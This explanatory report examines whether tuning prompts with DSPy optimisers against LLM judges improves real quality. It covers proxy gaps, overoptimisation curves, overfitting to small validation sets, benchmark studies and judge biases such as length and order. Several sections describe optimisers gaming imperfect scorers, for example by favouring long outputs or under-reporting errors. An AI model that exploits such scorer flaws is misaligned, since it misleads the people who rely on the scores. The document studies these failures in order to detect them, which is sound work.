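The judge's random error might have a standard deviation of 5 points. Across all the prompts anyone might write, from careless to expert, quality could easily have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the correlation between score and quality would be 0.95. Among 20 tuned prompts that are all decent, quality might have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the correlation would fall to 0.37 even though the judge is just as accurate. The highest of those 20 scores would be about 10 points above their average, but only 1.4 of those points would come from better quality.

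A systematic error in the judge's scores can make score and quality negatively correlated among the tuned prompts, even though they rise together over the whole range. Short summaries from poor prompts often leave out the drug or the procedure, so at first longer summaries get higher scores and readers prefer them too. Once every candidate includes these essentials, extra length mostly adds details like the sister's advice. If the judge still gives longer summaries higher scores after readers have started to dislike the length, the higher-scoring tuned prompts will tend to produce worse summaries.

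Research on summarisation has found that older automatic metrics can be poor at ranking the best systems. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) compared automatic scores with human ratings for smaller and smaller groups of top systems. On two datasets, the correlation fell as the group shrank and became negative for the smallest groups, although several metrics did better among the top systems on another dataset. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) notes that ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap, has close to zero correlation with human judgement when systems have very similar scores. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that researchers may not have collected enough human ratings to tell similar systems apart, which may explain some of these weak correlations.

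LLM judges have the same problem. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score several answers to each of 5,000 questions. Its scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47 over all the answers, but at only 0.27 once Landesberg removed the differences between questions. Adding deliberately bad answers raised the overall correlation to 0.82. So if the clinic tests its judge on a mixture of good and terrible summaries, the judge may agree closely with doctors even if it can't reliably choose between two tuned prompts. The clinic would learn more by testing the judge on summaries from the tuned prompts.

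### The proxy gap, and errors that do no harm

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) distinguishes the task reward, which is an output's actual quality, from the proxy reward, which is the score the optimiser receives for it. The proxy gap is the average proxy reward minus the average task reward. If the judge gives the tuned summariser's outputs an average score of 79, but their actual quality averages 70 on the same scale, the gap is 9.

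A gap that is the same for every output does no harm. A judge that gives each summary 9 points too many still ranks them correctly, so the optimiser picks the same prompt as it would with a perfect judge. The harmful errors are those that favour some outputs over others, so Wahi suggests checking how much the gap grows during optimisation and reporting both rewards separately. Suppose tuning raises the judge's average from 62 to 79 while real quality falls from 60 to 58. The gap grows from 2 points to 21, and the two rewards move in opposite directions, which is the clearest sign of overoptimisation. The clinic can't observe real quality directly, so it would have to estimate it, for instance with blind readers.

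Wahi mainly compares changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs and changing its prompt. Training the weights can make very rare outputs common, and the changes are hard to read. Selection leaves the model unchanged. A program samples several outputs for each input and returns the one with the highest score. It can return only what the model already produces, but a larger sample is more likely to include an output that the judge badly overrates. A tuned prompt is easy to read, but a single added line can change how the model handles every later input, so limiting the prompt's length doesn't guarantee that behaviour will stay close to the original.

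It would be natural to assume that the method with the most freedom is always the most dangerous. Wahi argues that it depends on where the judge's errors are, and illustrates this with a model that has only five possible outputs and two alternative judges:

| Output | How often the model produces it | Task reward | Score from judge A | Score from judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
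| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Judge A looks excellent. Over the model's ordinary outputs, its scores correlate at 0.93 with the task reward. Its mistakes concern d and e, which the model rarely produces. With selection, Wahi's formulas give these averages:

| Outputs sampled for each input | Average score from judge A | Average task reward |
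|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Moderate selection more than doubles the task reward, mostly by replacing outputs a and b with c. Heavy selection almost always yields e. Judge B overrates a, which already makes up half of the outputs, so selecting from just two samples lowers the task reward from 0.31 to 0.18.

Wahi also includes a simple mathematical stand-in for prompt optimisation, which can shift the model's probabilities only in a fixed pattern and up to a limit. It ended with a task reward of 0.60 under judge A, which was wrong about rare outputs, but 0.04 under judge B, which was wrong about a common one. The limit kept the stand-in from reaching the rare outputs, but the common one was still within reach. The clinic has the same problem as judge B if its judge overrates long summaries, since language models write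 those readily.

The paper relies on an example worked out with exact arithmetic on invented numbers and on published results, including incidents that Wahi had reported from production systems. It explains how tuning a prompt could lower quality, but it reports no new experiments with language models and can't show how often this happens.

### The rise and fall in real models

Gao and colleagues had already measured such a curve in 2022. They couldn't afford enough human judgements, so they let a large reward model, a network trained to predict which of two outputs people prefer, play the part of the human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised a language model's outputs against those, using either selection or reinforcement learning. The smaller models' scores kept rising. The large model's score, which stood for real quality, rose at first and then fell.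 For selection it followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where *d* measures how far the outputs have moved from the original model's, and α and β depend on the reward model. Quality peaks when *d* reaches α/2β. Larger reward models and more training data generally led to better results.

Normally distributed error that is unrelated to true quality can't produce a fall like this, as the same paper's formula shows. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this extremal Goodhart and distinguishes it from regressional Goodhart, where the chosen option is merely less good than its score suggested.

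Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) connect these experiments to the selection formula in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a large model in place of people. The best quality they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as one would expect from someone choosing among normal draws with noisy information about which is larger. More data therefore improves quality, but by less and less as the number of comparisons grows.

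Neither experiment tuned prompts. Gao and colleagues sampled up to 60,000 outputs per input, whereas DSPy typically tries tens of prompts, so prompt tuning may never get past the peak. But tuning could also do harm almost immediately, as with Wahi's judge B.

### Four causes and how to tell them apart

Suppose the clinic's tuned prompt has a much higher score and readers don't prefer it. There are four likely explanations, and each can be checked:

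| Cause | Sign that identifies it |
|---|---|
| Overfitting to a small validation set | The gain shrinks or disappears when the same judge scores new letters |
| A systematic error by the judge | The gain remains on new letters, but readers who answer the judge's own question disagree with the judge |
| A metric that omits something people value | Readers agree with the judge on its question, but still don't prefer the tuned prompt's summaries overall |
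| A human test that is too small or too noisy | The result fits both no preference and a useful one, and a larger or more careful test finds that readers prefer the tuned prompt |

Overfitting can be large even when all the candidate prompts are equally good. If a prompt's score on a single letter has a random standard deviation of 20 points, after accounting for how hard each letter is, its average over 16 letters has a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 20 equally good prompts will then appear about 9 points better than the average. With 160 letters, this apparent advantage falls to about 3 points.

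Hu and Tang found that validation scores can overstate how much DSPy's own optimisers improve a prompt. When GEPA had 16 validation examples for sorting bank customers' requests, its validation score rose by 18.8 points, but accuracy on 600 other examples rose by only 1.2. When the task was classifying questions by type, the gains were 38.8 and 19.2 points. With 256 validation examples, the two measures differed by at most 3 points. With 16 examples of the banking task, MIPROv2 returned prompts that were 1.6 points less accurate than the original, although their validation scores were 5 points higher.

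A prompt's gain over the starting prompt may also be due to chance. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) compared 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments, scoring each by its accuracy on the group of comments it handled worst. The best prompt beat the starting prompt by 1.9 points, but even if none of the 36 had been a real improvement, the best would have appeared to gain 2.7 points on average. On a different task, the gain was larger than chance would explain.

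Overfitting does less damage if it inflates every candidate's score by a similar amount, as *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) observes, because the best prompt still scores highest. The clinic can measure the inflation by scoring the original and tuned prompts on letters the optimiser never used. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 64 new examples removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still wrong by about 6 points. Confirming a gain of a few points would take a few hundred examples.

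Testing on new letters can't reveal an error the judge makes consistently. Wahi therefore treats new inputs and a second evaluator as tests for different problems. A second LLM judge might expose a quirk of the first, but both may favour long summaries. Human readers are a better check, provided they answer the same question as the judge. If the judge scored completeness, the clinic should ask readers which summary is more complete, then check whether their disagreements with the judge are related to length or some other feature.

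A judge can also be accurate but have criteria that are too narrow. *PRompt Optimization in Multi-Step Tasks (PROMST)* (2024) describes simulated tasks in which the original score counted only the goals or steps completed. In one task, collisions increased as the prompts' scores rose. The score measured completion accurately, so a better judge of completed goals would not have helped. The clinic's judge scores only accuracy and completeness, so it also doesn't account for reading time. To detect this, the clinic could ask readers which summary they would rather receive, separately from which is more complete. If brevity explains the difference between their answers, the clinic should add it to the metric before tuning again.

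Finally, the error may be in the human test rather than the metric. Gao and colleagues avoided human raters partly because measuring small differences in quality takes so many judgements. Careless reading makes these differences even harder to measure. If readers would choose the tuned prompt's summary 70% of the time when they pay attention, but choose at random on 40% of the pairs, the prompt's expected win rate is only 62%. The clinic can check for careless reading by showing some pairs twice, with the order reversed, and counting how often each reader picks the same summary both times.

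## Benchmark comparisons of DSPy with zero-shot prompting

Researchers usually compare DSPy with zero-shot prompting on tasks that have known answers. If the clinic wanted only the name of the drug in each letter, this kind of comparison would show which method works better for the doctor, because the score would depend on getting the name right. Seven studies from 2025 and 2026 compare the two methods this way, and two of them also score longer outputs such as translations and code. People supplied the correct answers in several of the studies, but in none did people compare a tuned prompt's outputs with those of a zero-shot prompt.

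### How much step-by-step reasoning already gives

Aali and colleagues, who found that tuning added almost nothing to an untuned program that reasons step by step, took their questions from HELM, a widely used test suite. The seven benchmarks cover science, school maths, medical exams, errors in medical notes and calculations from patient records, with between 308 and 1,000 test questions each. The optimisers never saw the test questions. Averaged over the benchmarks, each model's accuracy was:

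| Model | Plain zero-shot prompt | Untuned DSPy, step by step | Tuned with MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 65.7% | 65.3% |
| o3 Mini | 70.9% | 72.7% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 59.0% | 60.4% |

Step-by-step reasoning accounts for most or all of the improvement in every row except o3 Mini's. It helped most with calculations. On MedCalc-Bench, which asks for a value worked out from a patient's notes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 21.0% with the plain prompt and 35.3% with reasoning and no tuning. On HeadQA, which has multiple-choice medical questions, the same change raised its score only from 91.2% to 92.2%. Also on MedCalc-Bench, Qwen3 4B averaged 8.7% over three prompts that didn't ask for reasoning, two of them tuned, and 21.7% over three that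 did.

o3 Mini did slightly better, at 73.2%, with an untuned DSPy program that didn't ask for reasoning. It also gained least overall, probably because it reasons before answering whatever the prompt says. Many newer models do the same, so a tuned program may have less of an advantage over a plain prompt with them.

Tuning raised scores somewhat on IFEval, a benchmark in which a program checks whether outputs obey explicit instructions. Qwen3 4B scored 65.4% with an untuned direct program, 75.3% with reasoning, 78.4% after GEPA and 78.8% after MIPROv2. But on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, MIPROv2 lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 68.5% with untuned reasoning to 56.5%, well below the 64.7% it got with the plain prompt. MIPROv2 had only 35 validation questions for this benchmark, so it may have picked a bad prompt by chance. The researchers ran each optimiser once, so their results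 can't show how often this would happen.

The tuned prompts also cost more to use. MIPROv2 added about 1,800 tokens (word fragments), mostly demonstrations, to every question, while the untuned reasoning program added 164.

### A definition or an expert instead of an optimiser

A person can often improve a plain prompt by adding one piece of information. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, asked nine models to detect toxic or hateful messages in five datasets, using 1,000 messages from each. Accuracy averaged 80.3% with a zero-shot prompt that only named the category, 82.0% when they added the dataset's own definition of the category, 80.2% when DSPy chose demonstrations instead, and 81.5% with both.

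The average of 80.2% hides large differences between models. With DSPy's demonstrations, five models improved and four got worse. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose by 2.8 points, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell by 4.4. DSPy only selected demonstrations in this study, so an optimiser that rewrites instructions, such as GEPA, might have inferred part of the definition from the labelled examples. But the definition already existed, and copying it into the prompt required no search.

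Each addition helped less than one might expect. Across all the longer prompts, the models corrected only 34.8% of the answers they had got wrong zero-shot. Casanova and colleagues suggest that a model's existing understanding of "toxic" still influences its answers when the prompt defines the word differently. Models did better on a dataset when their own explanation of the term was closer to the dataset's definition.

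The studies so far used short zero-shot prompts. Sánchez-Torrón, Akselrod and Rauchwerk (2026), in *To Write or to Automate Linguistic Prompts, That Is the Question*, set GEPA against zero-shot prompts written by experts. The three work at Smartling, a translation company, and tested five models on three of its tasks. One task was to check translations from English into six languages. The model had to say whether a translation contained an error and, if so, give its type and severity. The researchers compared the answers with professional linguists' labels for 1,250 translations. The scores are F1, which here combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of real errors that the model reported:

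| Model | Finding errors: expert prompt | Finding errors: GEPA | Naming the type: expert prompt | Naming the type: GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

The expert prompt was better than GEPA's prompts at finding errors with all five models, and significantly so with three. GEPA's prompts were usually better at naming the type of error. The metric may partly explain their weaker error detection, because it gave a full point for recognising a clean translation but as little as half a point for finding an error if the model then got the type and severity wrong. A prompt could therefore score well by making the model less likely to report errors.

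The researchers also split the task into two steps, finding errors and then describing them. GEPA's two-step prompts were better than the expert's at finding errors with four of the five models, but none of them did as well as the expert's single prompt.

GEPA had two advantages in this comparison. It tuned a separate prompt for each language, whereas the expert prompt had to work for all six, and it had roughly 1,900 labelled translations to learn from. An expert can in principle write a prompt without labelled examples. A company without labels would have to include the cost of collecting them in the cost of tuning.

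### When labels are few or unreliable

Tuning can only teach a model to follow a distinction if the labels draw it consistently. Conway, Hada and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts*, used GEPA to tune prompts that pick out information from conversations between nurses at a change of shift. Two nurses independently labelled 203 artificial transcripts, and the researchers kept a quarter of these for testing. They measured the nurses' agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. With GPT-5.2, the results were:

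| Task | Agreement between the nurses | F1 before tuning | F1 after GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which items on a checklist did the nurses cover? | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Which passages give the situation, background, assessment or recommendation? | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Where does a nurse say that something is unknown? | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Where is the wording uncertain in any way? | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

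The last task had the lowest agreement and the smallest gain. The nurses' guidelines counted phrases such as "He looks fine now" as uncertain, but the two nurses rarely marked the same ones. The researchers kept only the labels on which both agreed, so a model lost points for flagging a phrase that only one nurse had marked, and rewording the prompt could not have fixed that.

The other three gains are harder to interpret because the baseline was an untuned DSPy program, not a prompt written by someone who knew the labelling rules. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, went from 0.13 to 0.84 at spotting unknown facts, a gain large enough to suggest that the original prompt hadn't made the task clear. A nurse might have fixed it with a sentence or two. The tuned prompts also did poorly on parts of the checklist, which the average doesn't show. Even after tuning, GPT-5.2 scored zero on whether anyone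 had asked about the patient's goals and preferences.

The gains disappeared with only a handful of labels. In *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025), 20 people wrote prompts that told GPT-4o how to rate the sentiment of tweets about COVID on a five-point scale. They revised their prompts at least four times with no correct answers to check against. At the end, each participant rated 50 tweets by hand, and the researchers scored all of that person's prompts against these ratings.

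The participants didn't improve much. Their average accuracy was 54.2% at first and 55.3% after four revisions. Nine of them had a better prompt by then, and ten had a worse one. The researchers then let DSPy tune the prompts, using the few tweets that participants had labelled along the way:

| Prompt | After one revision (2.5 labels on average) | After four revisions (10 labels) | End of session (11 labels) |
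|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own | 53.6% | 55.3% | 54.6% |
| Tuned with BootstrapFewShot | 52.6% | 52.6% | 53.5% |
| Tuned with COPRO | 56.5% | 55.4% | 52.8% |
| Tuned with MIPRO | 52.7% | 53.6% | 52.8% |

COPRO did best with the fewest labels and worst with the most, which looks more like chance than learning. A fourth set-up, which ignored the participant's instructions and used a generic DSPy prompt with the labelled examples, scored 53.3%. DSPy's documentation recommended BootstrapFewShot for about ten examples and MIPRO only for 300 or more, so this was hardly a fair test of MIPRO. It does show that an optimiser can fail to make up for missing labels when someone has only ten. He et al. suggest labelling at least 50 to 100 items before starting.

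The participants' ratings also show that a benchmark's "correct" answer may have little to do with what a particular user wants. Agreement among the participants was low (kappa = 0.25), and their agreement with the dataset's original labels was lower still (0.11). A prompt tuned to the original labels could have scored well on the benchmark even if most of these participants disagreed with its answers on most of the difficult tweets.

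Participants who saw GPT-4o's explanations for its ratings agreed with each other more than those who didn't (0.33 against 0.19). He and colleagues think the explanations drew the participants who saw them towards the model's view.

### A Turkish study in which zero-shot came out ahead

In *A Large-Scale Dataset and Citation Intent Classification in Turkish with LLMs*, Karaca and Eravcı (2025) sorted 2,650 sentences from Turkish computer science articles by the reason for citing another work, such as to support it or to disagree with it. A program tuned with MIPROv2 was right 86.5% of the time. They present this as an improvement on hand-written prompts, the better of which scored 83.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 85.0% with GPT-4o. But in a separate experiment on the number of demonstrations, both models beat the tuned program without any demonstrations, scoring 88.4%.

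The two figures aren't properly comparable. The paper doesn't give the instruction behind the 88.4% or name the model that ran the tuned program. It also describes a training set and a validation set but no test set, so MIPROv2 may have chosen its prompt on the same sentences that produced its score. That would have raised the tuned program's score, which makes its lower result more surprising. But if both scores come from the 530 validation sentences, the difference is only about ten sentences, and the researchers noticed that models sometimes classified the same sentence differently on different runs.

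The labels could have favoured the zero-shot prompt too. Annotators found it hard to tell some categories apart, so the researchers showed them predictions from GPT and Gemini before they chose a label. Whenever an annotator accepted a prediction in a doubtful case, the model's usual answer was counted as correct, and a prompt that changed that answer would lose a point.

Tuning might also have done harm because DSPy picked too many of its demonstrations from the majority category, sentences that cited other work only as background. GPT-4o was sensitive to demonstrations in any case, since its accuracy fell from 88.4% with none to 78.8% with five. The study therefore gives no good evidence that the tuned program was better than a decent zero-shot prompt, but it doesn't establish that it was worse.

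### Gains on very small test sets

Lemos and colleagues chose their five tasks to resemble those of a real company, and some of the test sets were tiny. One program chose which of several AI agents should speak next in a conversation. Tuning raised its accuracy from 85.7% to 90.5%, but that meant only 19 correct choices out of 21 instead of 18.

The tuned program that looked for contradictions in other prompts rose from 64.0% to 76.9%, or ten out of 13 test examples, after the researchers gave the optimiser some rules of their own, including a score of zero for any contradiction. The routing program had also received a hand-written tip and a rule. These improvements relied on both human input and the optimiser, which may be a sensible way to use DSPy but doesn't show that the software can replace the person.

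Two larger gains came from a program that looked for mistakes in computer code. GPT-4o-mini was right 37.3% of the time with a one-line instruction and 74.0% of the time after MIPROv2 rewrote the instruction. About half of the code samples contained mistakes, so the original prompt did worse than guessing, and almost any clarification would have helped.

The other gain came from adding demonstrations to a more detailed prompt, and its size depended on the metric used for tuning. Accuracy rose from 64.0% to 82.0% when the metric was agreement with the correct label, but only to 70.0% when it was recall, the share of faulty samples that the program caught. The untuned prompt already caught every faulty sample, mostly by raising many false alarms, so recall could not improve, and it does not penalise false alarms.

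In the jailbreak task, the tuned program's accuracy was 93.2%, compared with 82.9% before tuning and 59.0% for the long expert prompt. The 59.0% figure is probably a mistake, because the paper also gives the expert prompt a recall of 100% and a precision of 72.4%, and accuracy can't be lower than precision when recall is perfect. The cloud provider's safety filter blocked between two and eight of the 50 test prompts, depending on the program, so the programs didn't all answer the same prompts.

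### Correct answers in the wrong format

A score can fall even when the answers are just as good. Suppose a program marks maths answers by looking for a number after the words "The answer is". The original prompt includes worked examples that end this way, and the model copies that format. The tuned prompt drops the examples and asks the model to "state the final answer". The model still gets 18, but now writes it in a box. The marking program doesn't find the number and counts the answer as wrong, although a reader would see that it is right.

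An optimiser would normally reject such a prompt, because its score would fall during tuning as well. The problem arises when the final test uses a stricter marking program than the tuning did, or when a developer moves the prompt to another system. A tuned prompt can also gain points just by stating a format that the zero-shot prompt left out, as with the haiku rule. Reading twenty of the answers marked wrong usually reveals either problem.

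Lemos and colleagues may have run into a problem of this kind when they took a tuned prompt out of DSPy. They used MIPROv2 to improve an instruction for writing data-analysis code and tested it in a company's existing system on 50 requests, each run twice. The original instruction scored 87.5%. The tuned instruction scored 90% as an ordinary system message and did worse than the original only when the researchers placed it in an imitation of DSPy's full prompt template, where it scored 83%.

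DSPy's developers told the team that tuned prompts rely partly on how DSPy calls the model and may work less well outside DSPy. The paper doesn't identify the exact cause. An LLM judge gave these scores, and one criterion was that the code come without unnecessary explanation. A template with labelled fields could easily have led the model to add some. The difference could also be partly chance, since there were only 50 requests.

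An earlier version of the judge compared code with a correct solution and gave zero to code that solved the problem in a different way. The researchers removed the solution and asked the judge to assess the code on its own merits. The paper reports no check of the final judge's scores against those of human programmers.

### Translations, where many answers are acceptable

Of the tasks in these seven studies, Smartling's translations come closest to the clinic's summaries. The experts' prompt and GEPA's had the same material to work with, which could include a glossary, a style guide and similar earlier translations. The test set contained nearly 1,000 texts in ten languages. GEPA tuned its prompts to a mixture of two measures of closeness to a human translation, and the researchers also reported BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words the two translations share:

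| Model | Expert zero-shot prompt | Untuned DSPy | Tuned with GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.9 | 58.2 | 59.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.6 | 55.6 | 56.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.8 | 58.4 | 58.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.8 | 58.4 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.1 | 48.0 | 47.3 |

GEPA's prompt scored higher than the expert's with three models and lower with two. Only the difference with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which favoured the expert, was clearly more than chance. The March 2026 preprint concludes that each approach wins on different models. The later version, for the EAMT 2026 translation conference, more cautiously describes GEPA's prompts as competitive with the experts' and most differences as not significant.

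The third task was to correct 1,085 existing translations so that they used the terms in a customer's glossary. GEPA's prompts made the biggest difference when the researchers split the work into three steps. With GPT-5.4-mini, 91% of the expected terms then appeared in the translations, compared with 82% for the expert's prompts. BLEU, which is measured from 0 to 1, was 0.47 for GEPA's prompts and 0.48 for the expert's. When the researchers used a single prompt instead, the shares of expected terms were almost the same (90% and 91%).

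People who just want to read the text might not prefer the translations with more glossary terms. Sánchez-Torrón and colleagues conclude that tuning prioritised the presence of the terms over fluency. Some glossary entries also didn't fit the sentence. In "Start with lexical search", for instance, "search" is a noun, but the German glossary offered the verb *suchen*. A customer who has paid for a consistent glossary might still prefer the version with more of its terms.

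The team also tried three metrics for this task: BLEU, the amount of editing needed to match a human version, and an LLM judge. For three of the five models, the choice made almost no difference. For GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, tuning to the judge gave the best results on the other two measures as well. This is mildly encouraging for anyone without reference translations to tune against, but LLM-judge and word-overlap scores can match each other without reflecting what readers prefer. The researchers list the lack of human judgements among the study's limitations.

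A higher score on new examples is enough to justify tuning when the output is a label or a number and people agree on which answers are right. Even then, the tuned prompt should be compared with an untuned one that includes the definition, the answer format and a request to reason, and much of the gain tends to disappear in that comparison. These studies don't show whether readers would prefer the free text a tuned prompt produces. Aali and colleagues point out that free text usually has to be scored by an LLM or another trained model, which introduces that model's errors, and that step-by-step reasoning helps less reliably with long texts than with maths. The clinic could use these studies to decide whether to tune a prompt that extracts drug names. Before making that decision for its summaries, it would have to measure how often its judge and its doctors choose the same summary.

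## How well GPT-4 and later judges agree with human raters

Much of the confidence in LLM judges goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023). In the study, people and GPT-4 chose the better of two chatbots' answers, partly on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The paper also gave an early list of biases in LLM judges, which could favour answers that were longer, that appeared in a particular position in the prompt, or that the judge had written itself.

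Later figures are both above and below 80%. They are hard to compare because researchers measure agreement in several ways, some of which can make a judge look better than it is.

### What 80% agreement can hide

Suppose the clinic takes 100 letters and shows a doctor and the judge two summaries of each, one from the plain prompt and one from the tuned prompt. These are their (invented) choices:

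| | Judge picks tuned | Judge picks plain |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor picks tuned | 75 | 5 |
| Doctor picks plain | 15 | 5 |

They agree on 80 pairs. But the doctor picked the tuned prompt 80% of the time and the judge picked it 90% of the time. Two raters choosing at random in those proportions would agree on 74% of pairs (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.80-0.74}{1-0.74}\approx 0.23$$

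*p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the doctor and the judge had each picked the two prompts equally often, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60. For larger groups of raters, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

Precision and recall treat the doctor's choices as correct. Precision is the share of the judge's picks for the tuned prompt that the doctor agreed with, 75 out of 90 or 83%. Recall is the share of the doctor's picks for the tuned prompt that the judge also made, 75 out of 80 or 94%. Both are high, but the judge agreed with the doctor on only 5 of the 20 pairs where the doctor preferred the plain prompt. A judge that always picked the tuned prompt, without reading the outputs, would have a precision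 of 80% and a recall of 100%.

In *From RLVR to RLSVR*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to write better stories and had ten PhD students compare the results with stories from other models. Measured against the students' preferences, GPT-4o's verdicts on overall quality had a precision of 91.0% and a recall of 93.8%. The students preferred the newly trained model in 72% to 85% of comparisons, depending on the rival. If the average of 78% applies, GPT-4o agreed with the students on about 88% of all pairs (kappa about 0.63), but on only about two thirds of the pairs where they preferred the rival's story. The overall agreement is still good, but it comes from comparisons with a clear favourite. Each prompt also had only one reader, so it is unknown how often two students would have agreed.

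When raters give scores instead of choosing between outputs, researchers usually report a correlation, which shows whether the judge's scores rise and fall with people's, but not whether they are at the same level. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), an AI grader gave the top grade to 20 of 40 exams, and a second, following the same rules, gave it to 2. The second used a different model, but the researchers found that this wasn't the cause. The first graded each exam turn by turn during the conversation, while the second read the whole transcript afterwards. Two graders like these could correlate perfectly and still disagree about almost every top grade. Such a shift would not affect an optimiser that only ranks prompts, but it would change which outputs clear BootstrapFewShot's pass mark.

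### Four biases and how to test for them

The order in which an LLM judge sees two outputs can affect its verdict, because the verdict is a prediction based on the whole text of the prompt. *Ideation Arena* (2026) tested this by having each of 11 judges compare 500 pairs of research ideas, then repeat the comparisons with the order swapped. GPT-4o gave the same verdict on overall quality both times for only 45.0% of pairs, while the other ten judges did so for 70.6% to 92.5%.

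Wang and colleagues dealt with GPT-4o's order bias by asking for every verdict twice and recording a tie if the two contradicted each other. This removes the bias but discards many verdicts when the judge is inconsistent. As a check, they had GPT-4o compare untrained models with themselves, and the win rates were close to 50%. A metric that scores each summary separately, like the clinic's, avoids order bias.

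A bias towards longer answers is harder to deal with. A longer answer can meet more of the judge's criteria, and judges may have learned from people's ratings that longer answers tend to be better. Zheng and colleagues tested for this bias by padding answers with reworded copies of points they already contained, so a judge that preferred the padded version was responding to length alone.

In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) measured how closely judges' rankings followed length. They generated thousands of short persuasive arguments on five topics and had GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 compare them in pairs. Length alone accounted for 20% to 63% of the variation in the rankings, depending on the topic and on how the program assembled the arguments. Some of this effect may be justified, since a longer argument can include another good reason.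 In a later experiment, the researchers controlled for length by matching each argument in one group with one of almost the same length in the other. The clinic could do something similar by checking whether its tuned prompt still wins among pairs of summaries of about the same length.

Judges can also respond to style. The most direct test is to rewrite a summary in a more confident or polished tone without changing any facts and see whether the score changes. Other studies look for stylistic features that correlate with high scores. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a judge rated 120 short stories and tended to give higher scores to those with shorter sentences. The correlation between sentence length and the score for engagement was −0.70. The stories differed in other ways too, so short sentences may not have caused the high scores.

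*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports the opposite test, with the same output but a changed criterion. The researchers took 1,000 conversations about health and reversed the meaning of the criterion for each, so the verdict should have reversed too. The verdict reversed for only 16.8% of the answers written by one model and 32.2% of those written by another. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty, but most probably weren't. The judge seems to have relied mainly on a general impression of the answer. If the clinic's judge works like this, adding "prefer brief summaries" to its instructions may change its scores very little.

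Finally, a judge may favour text from its own model or a related one, possibly because it rates familiar wording more highly. Researchers test for this bias by comparing the judge's scores for its own family's outputs with other judges' scores for the same outputs. *IdeaScientist* (2026) found a negligible bias in Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, and a larger one in Claude 4.8, and used the Qwen model as its main judge partly for that reason. The study of stories tested the familiarity explanation. Higher-scoring stories were less predictable to Llama 3.1 70B, one of the study's judges, so familiarity probably wasn't the reason for their scores.

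This last bias, towards a particular model's text, matters less for tuning prompts than for comparing models. When the clinic tunes a prompt, the same model writes every summary, so the bias should raise the scores of all the candidate prompts by a similar amount. It would matter more if the clinic compared the model's summaries with a doctor's, or used a different model as the teacher for BootstrapFewShot.

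### Agreement between people as the yardstick

A judge's agreement with human readers means little unless we also know how often the readers agree with each other, because a judge can't agree closely with readers who disagree. Five studies from 2026 report both figures. In *The Alien Space of Science*, 50 people with postgraduate degrees and training in computer science or AI chose between AI-written research reports. Bamberger and colleagues asked 288 members of the public which of two arguments for banning single-use plastics was more persuasive. Experts scored research ideas for *InsightPro* and research proposals for *IdeaScientist*. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked experienced AI safety researchers to choose between proposals for experiments in their field.

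| Task | Judge | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between research reports | GPT-5.5 | 68% | 58% |
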